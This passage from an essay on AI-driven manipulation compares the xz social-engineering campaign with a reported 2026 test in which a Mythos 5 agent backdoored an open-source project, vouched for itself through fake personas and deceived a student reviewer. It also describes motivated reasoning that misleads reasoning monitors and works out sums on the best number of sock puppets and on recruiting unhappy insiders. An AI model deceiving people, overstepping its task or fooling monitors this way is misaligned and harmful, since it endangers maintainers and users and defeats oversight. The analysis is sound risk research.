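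Collin had no reason to connect the complaints with the offer of help. Each account was fairly ordinary by itself, since users of free software often complain and volunteers often offer to help. The complaints made the project look neglected, and Jia Tan was the obvious person to fix that.

The campaign needed only a few emails from a handful of names, so it was not limited by the number of people available to write them. The largest effort was Jia Tan's two years of competent, useful work. An AI could do such work on many projects at the same time and, if any widely used program would do, wait to see which maintainers grew tired. Running many instances would then be an advantage, but it would not help an AI that needed one particular program.

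### An AI agent with a second account

In July 2026 an AI tried something similar on its own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could break into a simulated computer network. It had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, and most came from one long effort by a single agent.

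That agent had wrongly concluded that it could solve its task through a real open-source project called myNetwork. It researched the maintainer and submitted a change that combined a real fix with hidden malicious code. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, came across the change while looking for projects that would strengthen his CV. He warned publicly that it was a trap. The agent denied this from the account that had submitted the change. Then, posing as an ordinary user of the software, it used a second account to report that it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. The first account thanked the second for its independent verification. Based on AISI's summary of the model's reasoning, The Record reports that the agent timed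 its endorsements to look like independent feedback. The agent also sent the maintainers messages under other invented identities, some of which urged them to accept the change.

The disguise partly worked. Demir took the agent for a human hacker because "it was clearly lying to me," he said in NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. He began to doubt his conclusion after both accounts answered him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). So he ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude to help examine it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change.

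A model from the same developer therefore helped expose the agent. The agent also lacked a record like Jia Tan's. Its accounts were new, and it needed approval within hours.

Mythos 5 was trying to finish a difficult exercise, and AISI does not claim that it wanted power. A faulty prompt had sometimes made the exercise look impossible by the intended route. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, or told it not to. The incident therefore shows that a model can invent false supporters on its own to reach an ordinary goal, but it doesn't show how often this would happen outside such tests.

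Separate agents also shared what they had learned, as premise 4 assumes, though on a tiny scale. One left public messages on GitHub, the site that hosts the project, offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise and explaining how to reuse its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used these instructions. The messages were public, so investigators could read them too.

### Did the agent know they were real people?

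Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) tested how much this belief mattered. Long tasks produce more text than a model can process at once, so software periodically replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation, or asked it directly what would happen if it continued.

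After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section that told it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the other six models tested showed a similar but smaller gap between answers and actions.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, reaching the conclusion that allowed it to continue. For instance, it took the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign that he was an AI himself. They warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads a model's thoughts, because the thoughts contain an innocent explanation. A developer's access to the logs may therefore be a weaker safeguard against manipulation than it seems.

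When Anthropic replayed the run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% applies only to runs that reach that point, and few did. But it gives some support to the inference that copies of a model fail together. If copies in the same position usually choose the same plan, a maintainer who has read about one attempt has a good idea of what to expect from the next.

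### How much false agreement is worth

The agent's second account and the complaints to Collin both relied on *false corroboration*, in which one party speaks through several personas and the listener takes their agreement as independent evidence. People are normally right to give weight to agreement, because if two strangers separately review the same code and approve it, the code can be harmful only if both are wrong. But the second approval adds no information if one agent controls both reviewers.

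An invented example shows what extra personas could gain. A maintainer starts out thinking that a proposed change is as likely to be harmful as safe. Honest reviewers approve a safe change 80% of the time and a harmful one 20% of the time. A trusting maintainer assumes that all reviewers are honest. A wary one allows a 5% chance that whoever submits a harmful change controls every reviewer. If *n* reviewers all approve, the wary maintainer compares

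chance of this if the change is safe = 0.8^n

chance of this if it is harmful = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^n

| Approvals, with no objection | Trusting maintainer's confidence that the change is safe | Wary maintainer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 77% |
| 2 | 94% | 88% |
| 3 | 98% | 90% |
| 5 | over 99% | 87% |
| 10 | over 99% | 68% |

The wary maintainer finds three approvals the most convincing. Ten honest reviewers would seldom all agree, even about a safe change, so unanimous approval from ten strangers starts to look arranged. Real people don't do this calculation, but many would find ten enthusiastic new accounts odd. An AI with a million instances would therefore need only about three personas in such a conversation, and one person with three email addresses could supply as many.

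When an AI contacts a million strangers under separate personas, it usually loses one listener per failure, unless someone connects the accounts. If several personas instead vouch for each other in front of one listener, exposing any of them discredits the rest. Each public endorsement also gives bystanders something to examine. The objection from Demir, who was not a target, outweighed the approvals because it was a claim about the code that anyone could test.

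False corroboration probably works best when the target can't check the claim. Collin could inspect Jia Tan's code, but he couldn't check whether users were really losing patience with him. An employee who hears from three supposed colleagues that a manager is corrupt might be in the same position, at least until she asks a colleague she has met.

### Two hundred people with access

Suppose 200 people hold the access an AI needs, and any one of them would be enough. With a million instances, the AI could assign 5,000 to each person, but it would still have only 200 targets. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that each person has a 1% chance of agreeing and a 5% chance of reporting the approach, and that a report puts all the others on guard.

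If the AI approaches them one at a time and the first report ends the attempt, its chance of success is very close to

0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.05) = 17%

On average, the attempt succeeds or fails after about 17 people. As in the earlier calculation about reporting, a larger pool would hardly improve the odds of success.

Approaching all 200 on the same day raises the chance of recruiting at least one to 87%. It also produces about ten reports to the employer, probably within days. Yeo's contacts took weeks or months to cultivate, and in that time the employer could question all 200 people. One recruit may also be too few if the employer requires several people to approve an important decision.

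Spare instances could research the targets and rehearse the conversations. At the prices assumed earlier, $1,000 per person, or $200,000 for the whole group, buys about 50 million words of this preparation for each target. Few systems administrators have left more than a small fraction of that many words in public, so the information would run out long before the money did. Instances can also rehearse with one of them playing the target, but the rehearsal is only as good as the portrayal, and an instance playing a suspicious engineer may share the blind spots of the instance trying to persuade her.

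Nobody has measured how well such preparation works on real insiders. In the opinion experiments, choosing the best of at least 12 possible replies made leading commercial models about 6% more persuasive. If an insider's chance of agreeing rose by the same proportion, from 1% to 1.06%, the chance of success in the one-at-a-time attempt would rise from 16.7% to 17.5%. Either doubling the chance of agreement or halving the chance of a report would raise it to 29%. An AI might therefore gain as much from trying to seem harmless as from trying to be persuasive.

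Choosing targets better could do more. Suppose research identified 20 people in the group who were unhappy at work, each with a 5% chance of agreeing and a 2.5% chance of reporting the approach. Approaching only those 20, one at a time, would succeed about 53% of the time. Yeo's handlers taught him much the same method when they told him to ask about work and money. It works only if the AI can see signs of the unhappiness, and the employer may be looking for the same signs.

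A small pool of insiders also gives an AI very little to learn from. At a 1% conversion rate, approaching 200 insiders would yield two successful examples, and Herley thought accurate targeting might need hundreds. The AI could practise on similar employees at other organisations, where failure would matter less. But those employees could report the approach, and security staff at different organisations exchange warnings, so the AI's intended targets might already have heard about it.
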